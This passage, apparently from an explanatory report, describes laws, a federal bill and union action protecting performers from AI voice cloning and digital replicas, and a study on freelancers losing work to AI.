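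These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and the union must renegotiate them every few years. They don't protect a singer from a stranger who clones her voice and posts the result online. Tennessee has had a law that covers such cases since 2024, but the singer may have to identify the stranger and pay a lawyer. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would extend this kind of protection to the whole country.

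Law can also help performers to bargain. In California, contract terms that let a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica have been unenforceable since January 2025 if they are vague about the replica's use and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for her. Britain has no specific right over replicas, and members of Equity, the performers' union, have tried to use their own bargaining power instead. In an indicative ballot in December 2025, 99 per cent of those who voted said they would refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure protection against AI.

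Illustrators and translators rarely have that bargaining power, because most are self-employed and work for many clients. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), based on interviews with creative workers, found that some freelance writers, designers and artists had already lost work to AI, while programmers with more stable jobs were worried but less affected.
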